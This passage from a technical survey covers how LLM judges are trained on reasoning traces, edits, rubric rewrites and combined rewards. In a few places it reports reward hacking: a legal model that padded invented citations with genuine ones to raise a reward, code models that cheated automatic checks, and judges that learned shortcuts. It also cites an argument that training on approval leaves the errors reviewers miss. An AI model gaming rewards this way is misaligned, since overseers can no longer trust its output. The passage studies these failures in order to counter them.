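With 16 traces per item, an item that the model gets right half the time is almost certain to stay in the training data. An item that it gets right 5% of the time stays with probability $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or about 56%, and one that it gets right 1% of the time stays with probability 15%. The items that drop out are those on which the model and the human disagree most consistently, and the judge has the most to learn from them. Sampling more traces helps slowly, since keeping 95% of the items with a 5% success rate would take 59 traces per item.

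High coverage doesn't show that the reasoning is good, either. A model that picked a grade from 1 to 5 at random would match the human 20% of the time, so 16 attempts per item would cover 97% of the items.

*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the missing items. Its judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, reads a contract and decides whether it supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 fixed statements. First attempts by this model and a larger one covered 86.2% of the 7,191 training items. The researchers then sampled up to 32 more traces from the small model and 8 from the large one on the items each had missed, which raised coverage to 96.5%.

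Most of the 253 items still uncovered concerned three of the 17 statements. A judge trained on the bare verdicts, which could use every item, beat the judge trained on selected traces by 21 percentage points on those three statements and by 8 points on the other 14. Missing examples probably explain part of the gap on the three hard statements, though it may have other causes too.

A developer can avoid dropping hard items by showing the model the human verdict and asking for reasons that lead to it. But a model that knows the verdict can usually invent reasons for it. The Michigan researchers tried this method with a safeguard when rewriting rubrics. They removed the rating from each explanation and kept it only if another model could still work out the rating from the remaining text. They did not use these explanations to train a judge.

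### Unsound traces get through

Matching the verdict also lets bad reasoning into the training data. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces are sound and that these match a two-way human preference 90% of the time. The remaining 40% are unsound and match by chance, half the time. The share of unsound traces among those that pass is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.20}{0.74} \approx 27\%$$

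The filter has reduced the unsound share only from 40% to 27%. A finer scale helps, because bad reasoning is less likely to reach the right grade by luck. If sound traces match a five-point grade 60% of the time and unsound ones 20%, the unsound share falls to 18%. But unsound reasoning often does better than chance. If the unsound traces simply favour the longer essay, and the longer essay is better in 80% of pairs, they make up 37% of what passes, little less than the original 40%.

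Studies have found similar rates of poor reasoning behind correct verdicts, including the 26% and 34% that Wang and colleagues measured in critiques. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges reviewed the work of AI agents on customer-service and data-science tasks, flagging each step that seemed wrong and explaining why. Experienced data scientists then marked every flag as right, correctly placed but poorly reasoned, or mistaken. Of the 844 correctly placed flags, 289 (34%) had poor reasoning, and a filter that checked only whether the flags matched human ones would have kept them all. The share was 31% when gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length before its critique and 41% when it reasoned briefly.

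Automatic checks can remove some of these traces. Besides checking that each trace matched the verdict, Nayakanti and colleagues scored it by whether its quotations appeared in the contract. They then compared the passages quoted in the chosen traces with those that human annotators had marked. Taking the first trace that matched the verdict gave an F1 of 0.675, and their selection method gave 0.694. The best possible choice from the same traces would have given 0.726, so their method achieved a little over a third of the available improvement. The check can only confirm that a quotation is genuine, and a genuine quotation may still have nothing to do with the verdict.

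### Letting people choose the steps

A developer could use the human labels in *Counsel* to select single steps, training a judge on the critiques that people marked as right and leaving out the other two groups. Pisupati and colleagues have not yet trained a judge this way. The annotators agreed well, with an alpha of 0.78 on a shared sample, and needed 20 to 30 minutes for each agent's full record.

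People reviewed only the flags a judge had raised, so their labels can teach a judge to drop bad complaints but not to notice faults it missed. Any method that selects from a model's own traces has the same limit. If none of the traces mentions that the high-street essay ignores disabled residents, filtering cannot add that point, but the teacher could write it in a few seconds.

*Through the Judge's Eyes* proposes a task for future datasets in which an annotator gives a rating, a model writes several reasoning traces that could lead to it, and the annotator picks the one closest to their own thinking. This would be much quicker than writing a trace. But people don't always know what swayed them, and an annotator may pick the most convincing trace over the most accurate one. A "none of these" option would at least show how often the model fails to produce a trace the annotator recognises.

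### Selecting a plan and its execution

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlanner, which divides a judge's trace into two parts. The judge first writes an evaluation plan from the user's request, without seeing the responses. If the request is to extract a pub's name and type from a text, the plan might be to check that the response gives both, that they match the text and that it adds nothing else. The judge then applies the plan to the two responses and gives a verdict.

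For each comparison, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order. A trace counts as correct if it reaches the right verdict. The judge first learns from a sample of correct traces by supervised fine-tuning. It then learns from pairs of correct and incorrect traces through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_0(c)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r)}{\pi_0(r)}\right]\right)$$

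where $c$ is the chosen trace, $r$ the rejected one, $\pi_0$ the model before this stage, and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may move from it. The loss has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry loss, with the trace's change in probability in place of a score. The rejected traces, which ordinary rejection sampling throws away, become useful here.

The DPO stage directly trains only the execution, although the paper presents it as improving both plans and executions. In the paper's formula, the two traces in a pair share the same plan and differ only in how they carry it out, so the plan's probability cancels when DPO takes the difference between them.

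An experiment with 2,500 mathematics problems separates the stages. Scores are for RewardBench, which the HelpSteer2 researchers also used.

| Llama-3.1-70B as a judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 84.0 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 86.2 |
| Trained on correct traces | 86.8 |
| Trained on correct traces, then on pairs | 90.5 |

Correct traces added only 0.6 points to what verdicts alone achieved, which could easily be chance, while learning from the contrast with incorrect traces added 3.7. Fresh traces also helped. The judge scored 92.5 after a single round of DPO on about 22,000 comparisons, and 93.9 when the same comparisons were split over two rounds, with new traces from the improved model in the second.

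The verdicts used in this training did not come from people. For general requests, the "better" response answered the real request and the "worse" one answered an altered version of it. For mathematics, the better response had the right final answer. On a larger benchmark, training raised the accuracy of a Llama-3.3-70B judge from 65.7% to 70.2% on pairs with checkable answers, but its accuracy on real human preferences between chatbot replies went from 65.9% to 65.6%. Selecting reasoning that matched the training labels brought the judge closer to those labels, not to human preferences.

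A written plan doesn't guarantee that each check in it is sound. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a judge supervised only on outcomes can reach the right preference even when the text doesn't support its judgments on individual criteria.

### Valuing a step by continuing from it

Comparing final verdicts gives every step of a trace the same credit. To value a single step, a developer can stop the trace after it, let the model finish many times, and count the successes. For a partial trace $s$ and $M$ continuations ending in verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_M$, the estimated value is

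$$\hat{Q}(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[v_m = y]$$

A step is helpful if the value after it is higher than the value before it.

The clearest experiment with this method is in mathematics, and its target is a correct answer instead of a human verdict. In *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a model solves problems in clearly separated steps, then completes each partial solution 16 times. The simplest rule labels a step good if any of the 16 attempts succeeds. This rule gives the same label to a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%, so the researchers also tried rules based on the change in success rate. A judge then reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes an analysis, and calls the step good or bad. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for matching the label.

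The best 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on a benchmark where people had marked the first wrong step in each solution. A classifier that was trained on the same labels as the judge but wrote no analysis scored 39.7. Labelling the steps for training took about 14 days on eight high-end GPUs.

StepWiser also tests rejection sampling. A smaller judge trained on a fixed set of selected analyses scored 23.1, slightly below the 24.1 of a classifier trained on labels alone. Reinforcement learning, in which the judge keeps writing new analyses as it improves, raised the score to 36.2. Reinforcement learning without written analysis still reached 34.3, so at this size most of the gain came from the training method. The larger judge depended more on its analysis, scoring 60.5 with it and 47.9 without it under the same labelling rule.

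*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cheaper way to get step labels. A judge labels every step and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct, and only that prediction earns a reward. The step labels should improve as long as predicting the outcome requires checking the steps. That condition plausibly holds in mathematics, but it is less certain for a preference between two essays, where length may predict the outcome quite well.

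Even for solvers, valuing steps by continuation can rate a step highly because the final answer is right, though the step itself contains an error. *ProRAG* (2026), which trains models to answer questions with a search tool, notes this problem and addresses it by having GPT-4o compare the reasoning in alternative steps from the same point.

The problem is probably worse for a judge, because a confident but empty sentence can lead it to a verdict, whereas such a sentence rarely helps a model find the right number in mathematics. Suppose that after "The writing is lively", 4 of 16 continuations end in the teacher's grade of 2. Adding "Nothing supports the claim about trade" raises this to 12, and adding "The essay is too short" instead raises it to 11. The method gives the two complaints almost the same value, and 16 continuations are too few to tell 12 from 11. A sentence that just called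 the essay weak might score higher than either, because it makes a low grade more likely without examining the essay. The value of a step therefore partly measures how strongly it pushes the judge towards the grade.

### Why verdicts alone sometimes work

*Through the Judge's Eyes* says its comparison with ratings alone confirms that traces are essential. Yet *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the experiment on philosophical critiques, more than halved its judge's error on one split without traces. The two experiments differ in several ways, though.

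| | Stories, essays and other texts | Philosophical critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | An 8B model made to reason at length before answering | Qwen 3.6-27B |
| Effect of dropping the reasoning before training | Not measured | Error of 0.1082 instead of 0.0997 |
| Training target | The exact rating | A bell curve around the rating |
| Output | One whole-number rating | An average over ten digits |
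| Length of training | Until validation results stopped improving | 3 or 12 passes through the data |

The starting model looks like the best explanation. The 8B model had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length before answering, and training on ratings alone made it answer immediately. Its score of 0.191 after that training may be a large improvement on what it could do without reasoning, or the training may have damaged the model. The experiment did not include a no-reasoning score from before that training, so it is unclear which is true. For philosophical critiques, by contrast, Qwen lost little by answering immediately.

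The bell-curve target and the averaged output could also have helped the philosophy judge. Exact labels don't always lead to failure, though, since the contract judge's accuracy rose by 15 points after training on exact verdicts.

Longer training clearly helped the philosophy judge, while the 8B judges stopped after 100 training steps without improvement. At 128 examples per step, that is more than twenty passes through the stories but less than one through the chatbot replies, where training on ratings alone did worst. Too little training might explain the chatbot results, although training on ratings alone helped on the essays, a dataset nearly as large. These pass counts are correct only if each task had its own judge. The paper says that the ratings came "from all available training data across all tasks", which may mean that one judge had to learn all eight criteria while each judge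 trained on traces specialised in one.

Another difference appears when the experiments that tried both methods stand side by side.

| | Who wrote the traces | Before training | Verdicts alone | Selected traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Through the Judge's Eyes* (average tau) | DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |
| Nayakanti and colleagues (accuracy) | The judge's own starting model (80%) and a larger model | 74.7% | 89.6% | 79.7% |
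| Saha and colleagues (RewardBench) | The judge's own starting model | 84.0 | 86.2 | 86.8 |

Selected traces had a clear advantage only when a much larger model wrote them. Some of that advantage may therefore come from imitating a better reasoner, and the human ratings may contribute less than the paper suggests. Training a judge on unfiltered DeepSeek-R1 traces would test this, but the Michigan researchers did not include that comparison.

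The contract experiment also suggests that a judge may not need traces to learn to give reasons. The judge trained on bare verdicts had never practised quoting its evidence in training, but when the researchers asked it to, its quotations matched the human-marked passages about as well as those of the judge trained on selected traces (F1 of 0.564 and 0.556, up from 0.493). Each method had only one training run, and 1.4 points of the 10-point accuracy gap came from outputs that the trace judge failed to finish properly. A second pass through the data did not help the trace judge.

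Large gains from labels alone still need checking, which is why *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested its judge on reworded critiques. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained small judges, on labels alone, to find the step where an AI agent's task went wrong, and Qwen3-8B's score rose from 51.4% to nearly 100%. When the task records ran further but kept the same faulty step, the trained judges lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained 8B model lost 4.5. The trained judges had apparently learned where the records tended to stop.

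No experiment has directly tested any of the explanations for the failure on stories and other texts, because none changed one factor while holding the rest fixed. The easiest test would be to run the untrained 8B model without its reasoning on the same texts. If it scored far below 0.191, that would mean training on ratings alone had improved the model considerably, and the apparent failure came mostly from removing its reasoning.

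## Correcting and improving the judge's reasoning

Correcting a judge's reasoning trace can add a point that none of its existing traces contains, which selecting among those traces can't do. A person or a model edits the trace, and the edited version becomes the training target.

One of the judge's four traces about the high-street essay reads: "The writing is lively. The examples support the claims well. Grade: 4." The teacher gave the essay a 2, partly because it offers no evidence that shops would gain trade. A developer can correct the trace in three ways.

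| | What changes | What the judge writes or learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| A person edits the trace | The teacher replaces the second sentence and the grade | "The writing is lively. Nothing supports the claim about trade. Grade: 2." |
| The judge revises its own trace | The judge gets a hint to check the evidence about trade, and tries again | "The writing is lively, but no figures or examples back the claim about trade. Grade: 2." |
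| Someone rewrites the rubric | The rubric gains the line "A claim without evidence limits the grade to at most 2" | "The claim about trade has no evidence, so the grade can't exceed 2. Grade: 2." |

An edited or revised reasoning trace changes how the judge grades other essays only after the judge has trained on it, whereas a new rubric applies to every essay immediately and works even for models whose parameters the developer can't change.

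### What an edit adds to a grade

The grade of 2 shows that the trace went wrong, but not where. Reinforcement learning on the grade therefore makes both the false sentence and "The writing is lively" less likely, although the teacher objected only to the false one. The teacher's edit shows which sentence is false and replaces it with a true one.

Without an explanation from the evaluator, a model has to guess what the evaluator objected to. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a project in which a model improves example answers by two methods. One method gives the model the experts' written criticisms. The other gives it only the answer the experts voted best and the alternatives, so the model must infer from its own "domain knowledge" why the winner was better.

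An edit also teaches the judge to continue well from its own opening, which copying a teacher's full reasoning does not.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows that one edit can supply three kinds of training signal. The model can imitate the edited version, learn to prefer it to the original, or learn to write drafts that need less editing, with the amount of editing as a penalty. The paper studies writing assistants whose users edit drafts, but the same signals are available when a teacher edits a judge's trace.

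For the preference pair, a developer can use the DPO loss from the EvalPlanner experiment. Let $p$ be the part of the trace before the edit, $e$ the edited text from there on, and $o$ the original text from there on. The loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e \mid x,p)}{\pi_0(e \mid x,p)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid x,p)}{\pi_0(o \mid x,p)}\right]\right)$$

The probability of $p$ appears in both versions and cancels, so training no longer penalizes "The writing is lively." If the developer also cuts both traces off right after the edited sentence, the comparison covers only the two sentences.

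Misra and colleagues warn that users may improve a draft only partly, which makes the result a poor text to imitate. It still forms a valid pair with the original, because it is better. The teacher's edit, for instance, still leaves out the disabled residents. A judge trained to imitate it would learn to treat the critique as complete, whereas a judge trained on the pair would learn only that the edit is better than the false original.

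The amount of editing is probably the least useful of the three signals for a judge. Changing "well" to "badly" in "The examples support the claims well" reverses the criticism by replacing one word, while rephrasing a sentence that was already true could replace ten words.

### Datasets of human corrections

The benchmark in *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a good model for such data, although its steps come from models that solve problems with tools such as a search engine or a calculator, not from judges. Each of its 485 problems needs a chain of tool calls. The solver first writes a plan and then works in steps, each consisting of a thought, a choice of tool and an input for the tool.

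Human annotators marked each step correct or incorrect and had to rewrite the incorrect ones. The solver then continued from the corrected step, so an early mistake did not invalidate all the later steps. This process produced 1,731 step labels.

Nath and colleagues used the rewrites to test 16 models as judges. When shown an incorrect step and its human correction, o1-preview picked the correction 80% of the time, GPT-4 60% and Llama 3.1 8B 58%, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that reward models trained on step labels ranked solutions better than those trained on final answers. But a language model made the corrections in that training data, so the experiment doesn't show how much human edits would help in training.

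A teacher could work through a judge's trace in the same way, rewriting each faulty sentence before the judge continues. But ToolComp's problems have final answers that a program can check. When four strong models all disagreed with the recorded answer, the researchers reviewed the problem. An essay has no such answer, so a mistaken edit to the judge's reasoning would be harder to find.

Datasets of human-edited judge traces seem rare. *HelpSteer3* (2025), a companion to the preference data of the same name, has feedback and edits from more than 7,000 annotators, but the edits are to the responses, not the feedback.

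The closest match is a classroom study, *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1,349 pieces of model-written feedback on students' short answers, together with the versions that 117 teachers finally sent. The teacher first gave the verdict by marking an answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and the model then wrote feedback with reasons to fit that verdict.

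### Editors who follow the draft

The teachers sent 77.8% of this feedback unchanged, which leaves only 299 edited pieces. Their edits mostly shortened the feedback, from 48 words to 41 on average, and often reduced an explanation to a brief correction. This may suit a student who would be put off by a long message, but it is a drawback for training a judge because it removes the reasoning the judge is supposed to learn.

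About half the teachers never edited their feedback, while the most active tenth edited roughly two-thirds or more of theirs. A judge trained on the edits could therefore learn the preferences of a few active editors.

Even a small edit can add something important. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a trial in which teaching assistants reviewed machine-written feedback on university students' work. The feedback could be too generic for students who had nearly got a term right. One teaching assistant kept the draft and added "What kind of substitutes are they?", which showed the student what was missing. But the teaching assistants tended to find the machine's first drafts "good enough" and rarely asked for another.

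A teacher who leaves a draft unchanged may think it is good, or may have stopped looking for problems after seeing a plausible text. Borchers and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because no comparable group of teachers wrote feedback without a draft.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations by theme. Some saw a language model's suggested labels, while a control group did not. People who saw suggestions often adopted them, which changed how common each label was. The same model scored significantly higher when the researchers used these people's labels as the reference.

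The suggestions did not save time, either. On the main dataset, people took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. But people felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

A teacher who corrects a judge's traces could also be influenced by them. If the developer then measures the judge against the teacher's corrected grades, some of the agreement will come from that influence. To avoid this, the teacher can grade a separate set of test essays before seeing any of the judge's work.

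A developer can also check whether an edit changed more than the wording, for example by having the judge continue many times from the original sentence and from the edited one. If the grades are the same, the edit probably had little effect on the evaluation, though it may still have corrected a minor fact.

### The judge as its own editor

Self-revision requires fewer resources and can make use of items that selection discards because every sampled trace reaches the wrong verdict. Reinforcement learning on verdicts gets no training signal from these items either, because all the rewards are equal and every advantage is therefore zero.

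EnGRICH, the method by Li and colleagues that rewards a judge for covering the points in human critiques, includes a revision step for these cases:

1. A helper model, trained on human critiques, lists the points that a good critique of the two responses should cover.
2. It marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in one of the judge's failed critiques.
3. The judge reads the list and the marks, and writes a new critique and verdict. It does not see the human preference or learn that its verdict was wrong, since it could then simply switch to the other response.
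4. The new critique replaces the old one only if it reaches the human preference.

Training then raises the probability of the new critique given only the original request and responses, so the judge learns to write such critiques without the list.

Li and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes to a 12-billion-parameter judge.

| | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks | Correct verdicts with unreliable critiques |
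|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| Without revision | 69.3% | 19.9% |
| Without the reward for covering points | 68.2% | 25.8% |

Revision helped a little, and more than half of its effect on accuracy came from one benchmark. Rewarding the judge for covering the right points helped more. One reason revision helped less may be that the test for keeping a revision is weak. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that changes its verdict for a bad reason passes as easily as one that found its mistake.

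EnGRICH takes its hints from a model trained on human critiques and uses human preferences to select which revisions to keep. Revision without a reliable check can make answers worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports on a system that revised its answers using feedback from a judge without access to the material it needed. On instruction-following tasks, the system performed worse than a copy that got no feedback, and its results fell with each further round.

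That experiment tested answers rather than a judge's own critiques, but the risk is similar. A judge asked only to improve its trace about the high-street essay gets no new information. It may notice the missing evidence on a second reading, but it may also invent another fault because it was asked for changes, and the next revision would then build on that invented fault.

### Rewriting the rubric

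Sometimes the judge reasons badly because the rubric says too little. In the story dataset that the Michigan researchers used, the rubric describes a 2 for complexity as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements", which leaves a good deal to the reader. *Through the Judge's Eyes* describes how they rewrote such rubrics using the traces that had reached the human rating:

1. They sampled 10 traces for each rating level, and a language model summarised the common reasoning as step-by-step instructions.
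2. They sampled 50 traces for each level and extracted short criticisms, such as "The lack of a coherent plot".
3. They grouped similar criticisms and kept the most typical ones in each group. This was meant to remove criticisms that don't represent the level, since even a good story can have a flaw.
4. A language model turned the typical criticisms into a fuller description of each level.

They gave the old and new rubrics to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, without training any of them.

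| | Original rubric | Rewritten from DeepSeek-R1 traces | Rewritten from gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kendall's tau with human ratings** | | | |
| Average of eight criteria | 0.316 | 0.361 | 0.341 |
| Story complexity | 0.428 | 0.512 | 0.401 |
| Story engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 0.391 |
| **Agreement between the models (intraclass correlation)** | | | |
| Average of eight criteria | 0.580 | 0.621 | 0.607 |
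| Story complexity | 0.613 | 0.700 | 0.771 |
| Story engagement | 0.883 | 0.810 | 0.823 |

On average, the new rubrics brought the models closer to people and to one another. But on the two story criteria, some rubrics increased one kind of agreement and reduced the other. The complexity rubric from gpt-oss-120b traces made the models agree much more with one another and slightly less with people. Both new engagement rubrics made the models agree less with one another and more with people. The paper suggests that the original engagement rubric had produced superficial agreement among the models, based on a shared bias, and the rise in tau with human ratings fits that explanation.

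Which part of the rewrite helped more depended on what the original rubric lacked. For the correctness of chatbot replies, new instructions alone raised tau from 0.354 to 0.374, while new level descriptions alone raised it only to 0.359. For the consistency of news summaries, the new level descriptions helped more than the new instructions.

A rewritten rubric can also change what a criterion means. The new complexity rubric describes stories at level 2 as having "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected" elements. In the paper's example, this wording helped move Claude's score from 1 and DeepSeek's from 3 to the human rating of 2. But fragmentation mainly concerns coherence, which the dataset rates separately. Perhaps the human raters also marked fragmented stories down for complexity, which the higher tau makes plausible. The new rubric would then describe their practice better than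 the official one did, but it would be worse for a developer who wants to measure complexity alone.

Earlier methods rewrote rubrics using human scores, without selected traces. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced AutoCalibrate, in which GPT-4 drafts many sets of criteria from small samples of expert-scored texts. The method keeps the drafts whose scores best match the experts' and has GPT-4 revise each one using examples where the scores differ strongly. It then picks the best of all the drafts and revisions.

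On one set of news summaries, the average Spearman correlation with human scores was 0.578 without criteria, 0.614 with the best draft criteria and 0.638 after revision. About two-fifths of the gain came from revision. One revision added a fluency criterion that a summary should not be "a list of bullet points". The experts' scores apparently reflected this preference, which the draft had omitted.

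In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) also show the model the reasons it gave for its scores. In each of ten rounds, the model scores ten essays, compares its scores and reasons with the human scores, and proposes a new rubric. They keep the new rubric only if it raises weighted kappa on 100 other essays.

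Rewriting the rubric improved four of the five models on one essay dataset, but only two of the five on the other. On the first dataset, a rubric that began as a single sentence reached a weighted kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.26 for the detailed rubric written for human graders. On the second, rewriting the human rubric lowered weighted kappa from 0.58 to 0.56. A rubric that scores best on 100 essays may do so partly by luck, which could explain why some rewrites didn't help on new essays.

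### When the judge sees more than the evaluator

EnGRICH, AutoCalibrate and Harada and colleagues' method all accept a revision only if it matches human verdicts. This works when the judge makes a mistake that the human evaluator doesn't. But suppose again that the teacher gave the essay a 2 after overlooking a footnote that cites a survey of shopkeepers. These methods would reject a revised trace that mentions the survey and gives a 3, but accept one that gives a 2 and includes the sentence "Nothing supports the claim about trade."

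Suppose a teacher wrongly passes or fails 10% of essays. One judge is wrong on 5%, independently of the teacher, so it agrees with the teacher on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 86%. A second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the teacher, so it agrees on 100%. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees with the teacher most often will pick the second, which is wrong twice as often as the first.

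*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses a more serious version of this problem, in AI agents that do safety research. The paper calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. If these agents are trained on human approval, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they tend to miss, so approval no longer shows that the work is correct.

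The argument applies more strongly to some judging tasks than to others. Marking a school essay is fuzzy, but an experienced teacher who takes enough time can probably do it well. Grading objections to philosophical arguments may be closer to the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In either case, a developer who wants the judge to improve on the evaluator's first verdict needs evidence other than that verdict that a revision is better.

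The most accessible evidence is whether the evaluator changes their mind on reflection. If the teacher reads the footnote and changes the grade to a 3, the revised trace was right by the teacher's own standard. Rechecking helped in Cooper and colleagues' test of expert ratings, but Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that people endorse plausible text too easily. It would be safer to show the teacher both traces in random order, without saying which is the revision, and ask which claims the essay supports. Even then, reflection can't correct a mistake the teacher would make every time.

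A stronger panel can catch some of those mistakes, though none exists for the hardest questions. Bowkis and colleagues propose studying tasks that experts can supervise but non-experts can't, using the experts' evaluations as the ground truth. For example, a developer could train a judge on a novice teacher's grades, improve its reasoning, and test whether its grades move closer to those of senior examiners, which it has never seen. However, the examiners might just have a different standard, as the experts and crowdworkers who rated the same news summaries apparently did.

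Facts that emerge later don't depend on anyone's standard. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff. For example, a judge of research proposals could predict which experiments would work. But facts settle only some questions. If the town closes its high street and the shops gain trade, the essay's claim was true, but the essay may still have supported it poorly.

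Evaluators can also judge a critique by the revisions it leads to. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), three doctoral students compared critiques of 200 responses, as well as the answers that models had revised using those critiques. Pairs of students agreed on which critique was better 58.5% to 63% of the time, and on which revised answer was better 73.5% to 79.5% of the time. People may therefore find it easier to recognise a better revised answer than a better critique.

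Li and colleagues tested EnGRICH this way. They gave its critiques to two other models, which revised answers to open-ended requests and to mathematics and programming problems. The answers improved more than they did with critiques from competing judges. Judging whether an essay has improved depends on a person's opinion, unlike in mathematics and programming. A false critique of an essay can also pass the test. A student who is told that nothing supports the claim about trade might add a second source, which would improve the essay even though the complaint was wrong.

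## Combining reasoning and verdict signals in training

Developers combine rewards for reasoning and verdicts because a judge's reasoning can deteriorate when only its verdicts are rewarded, and its verdicts go unsupervised when only its reasoning is rewarded. The way they combine the two determines how much reward a judge can get for doing well on only one. In the table below, the reasoning and verdict scores each range from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the size of a bonus.

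| How the signals combine | Right verdict, worthless reasons | Good reasons, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| In stages: imitate reasoning, then reinforce verdicts | Full reward in the last stage | Nothing in the last stage |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.5 | Up to 0.5 |
| Bonus for reasons, paid only if the verdict is right | 1 out of a possible 1 + $\lambda$ | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 0 |

A developer can also leave training as it is and merge separate scores when the judge is in use.

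### Imitation first, verdicts second

The judges in the Meta and Yale study that copied reasoning were trained in this order. If the second stage rewards only verdicts, the judge may lose the reasoning it learned in the first.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, added rewards for reasoning to the second stage. Several large models compared pairs of chatbot replies, discussed their disagreements and reached a joint verdict. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human one, and trained one 14-billion-parameter model to write every speaker's part in such a discussion. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verdict, the quality of the discussion, the decision whether to have one, and the format.

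| Qwen3-14B as a judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.2 | 72.3 |
| Imitation of verdicts alone | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| Imitation of discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning, fixed weights | 89.7 | 85.0 |
| Then reinforcement learning, adaptive weights | 91.3 | 87.5 |

RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle differences in content. Imitation produced most of the gain on both benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with fixed weights added little, probably because some rewards soon stop being informative. For example, the judge mastered the format after about 50 steps. The adaptive version raises the weight of any reward below its target and lowers the weight of any above it.

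It is hard to tell how much the reasoning rewards contributed. When the researchers removed any one of the three non-verdict rewards, the RewardBench score fell to between 88.2 and 89.0, lower than with no reinforcement learning. Either the rewards work only together, or differences of about a point are partly due to chance.

### Adding the rewards

When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, the reward that varies most within a group of traces has the most influence on training, so the weights can be misleading. Qian and colleagues therefore standardise each reward within its group before adding the rewards together.

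So do Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, who trained a judge at the bank Capital One to decide whether a user's request breaks each of a list of policies. Their verdict reward also depends on what the reasoning achieved. When the judge chooses to reason about a policy, the researchers sample a second verdict without reasoning and compare the two:

| Verdict without reasoning | Verdict with reasoning | Reward |
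|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 |
| Right | Right | 1.0 on hard cases, 0.8 on easy ones |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.25 |

This rewards reasoning that helps, regardless of how it reads, though a single sampled verdict is a noisy estimate of what the judge would have decided without reasoning. The effect on accuracy was small. The judge's average F1 was 89.3 when it never reasoned, 89.7 when it always did, and 90.3 when it chose whether to reason for each policy.

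Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't stop a model from earning one without the other. The clearest evidence comes from models that solve problems, so it applies to judges only by analogy. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a model with an extra reward for the share of its legal citations that were genuine. The model learned to raise that share by adding genuine citations alongside its invented ones, without getting much better at applying the law. Switching the reward off once it had stopped helping lowered the citation score but improved the legal work.

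*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares adding two rewards with multiplying them. One reward came from an automatic check of the solution and the other from a discriminator, a second model that could detect cheating. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference. On a programming task where cheating was easy to learn, adding the rewards still rewarded solutions that the discriminator had flagged, because they passed the automatic check, while multiplying gave them no reward.

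### Multiplying the rewards

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues use a product for the judge itself. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and a meta-judge matches them one-to-one with the human's, as it does for rationale consistency. The reward for reasons is their average precision,

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

where $|R_h|$ is the number of human reasons, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason has a match and 0 if not, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that have one. The hybrid reward is

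$$R_{\text{final}} = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the human's verdict and 0 for the other.

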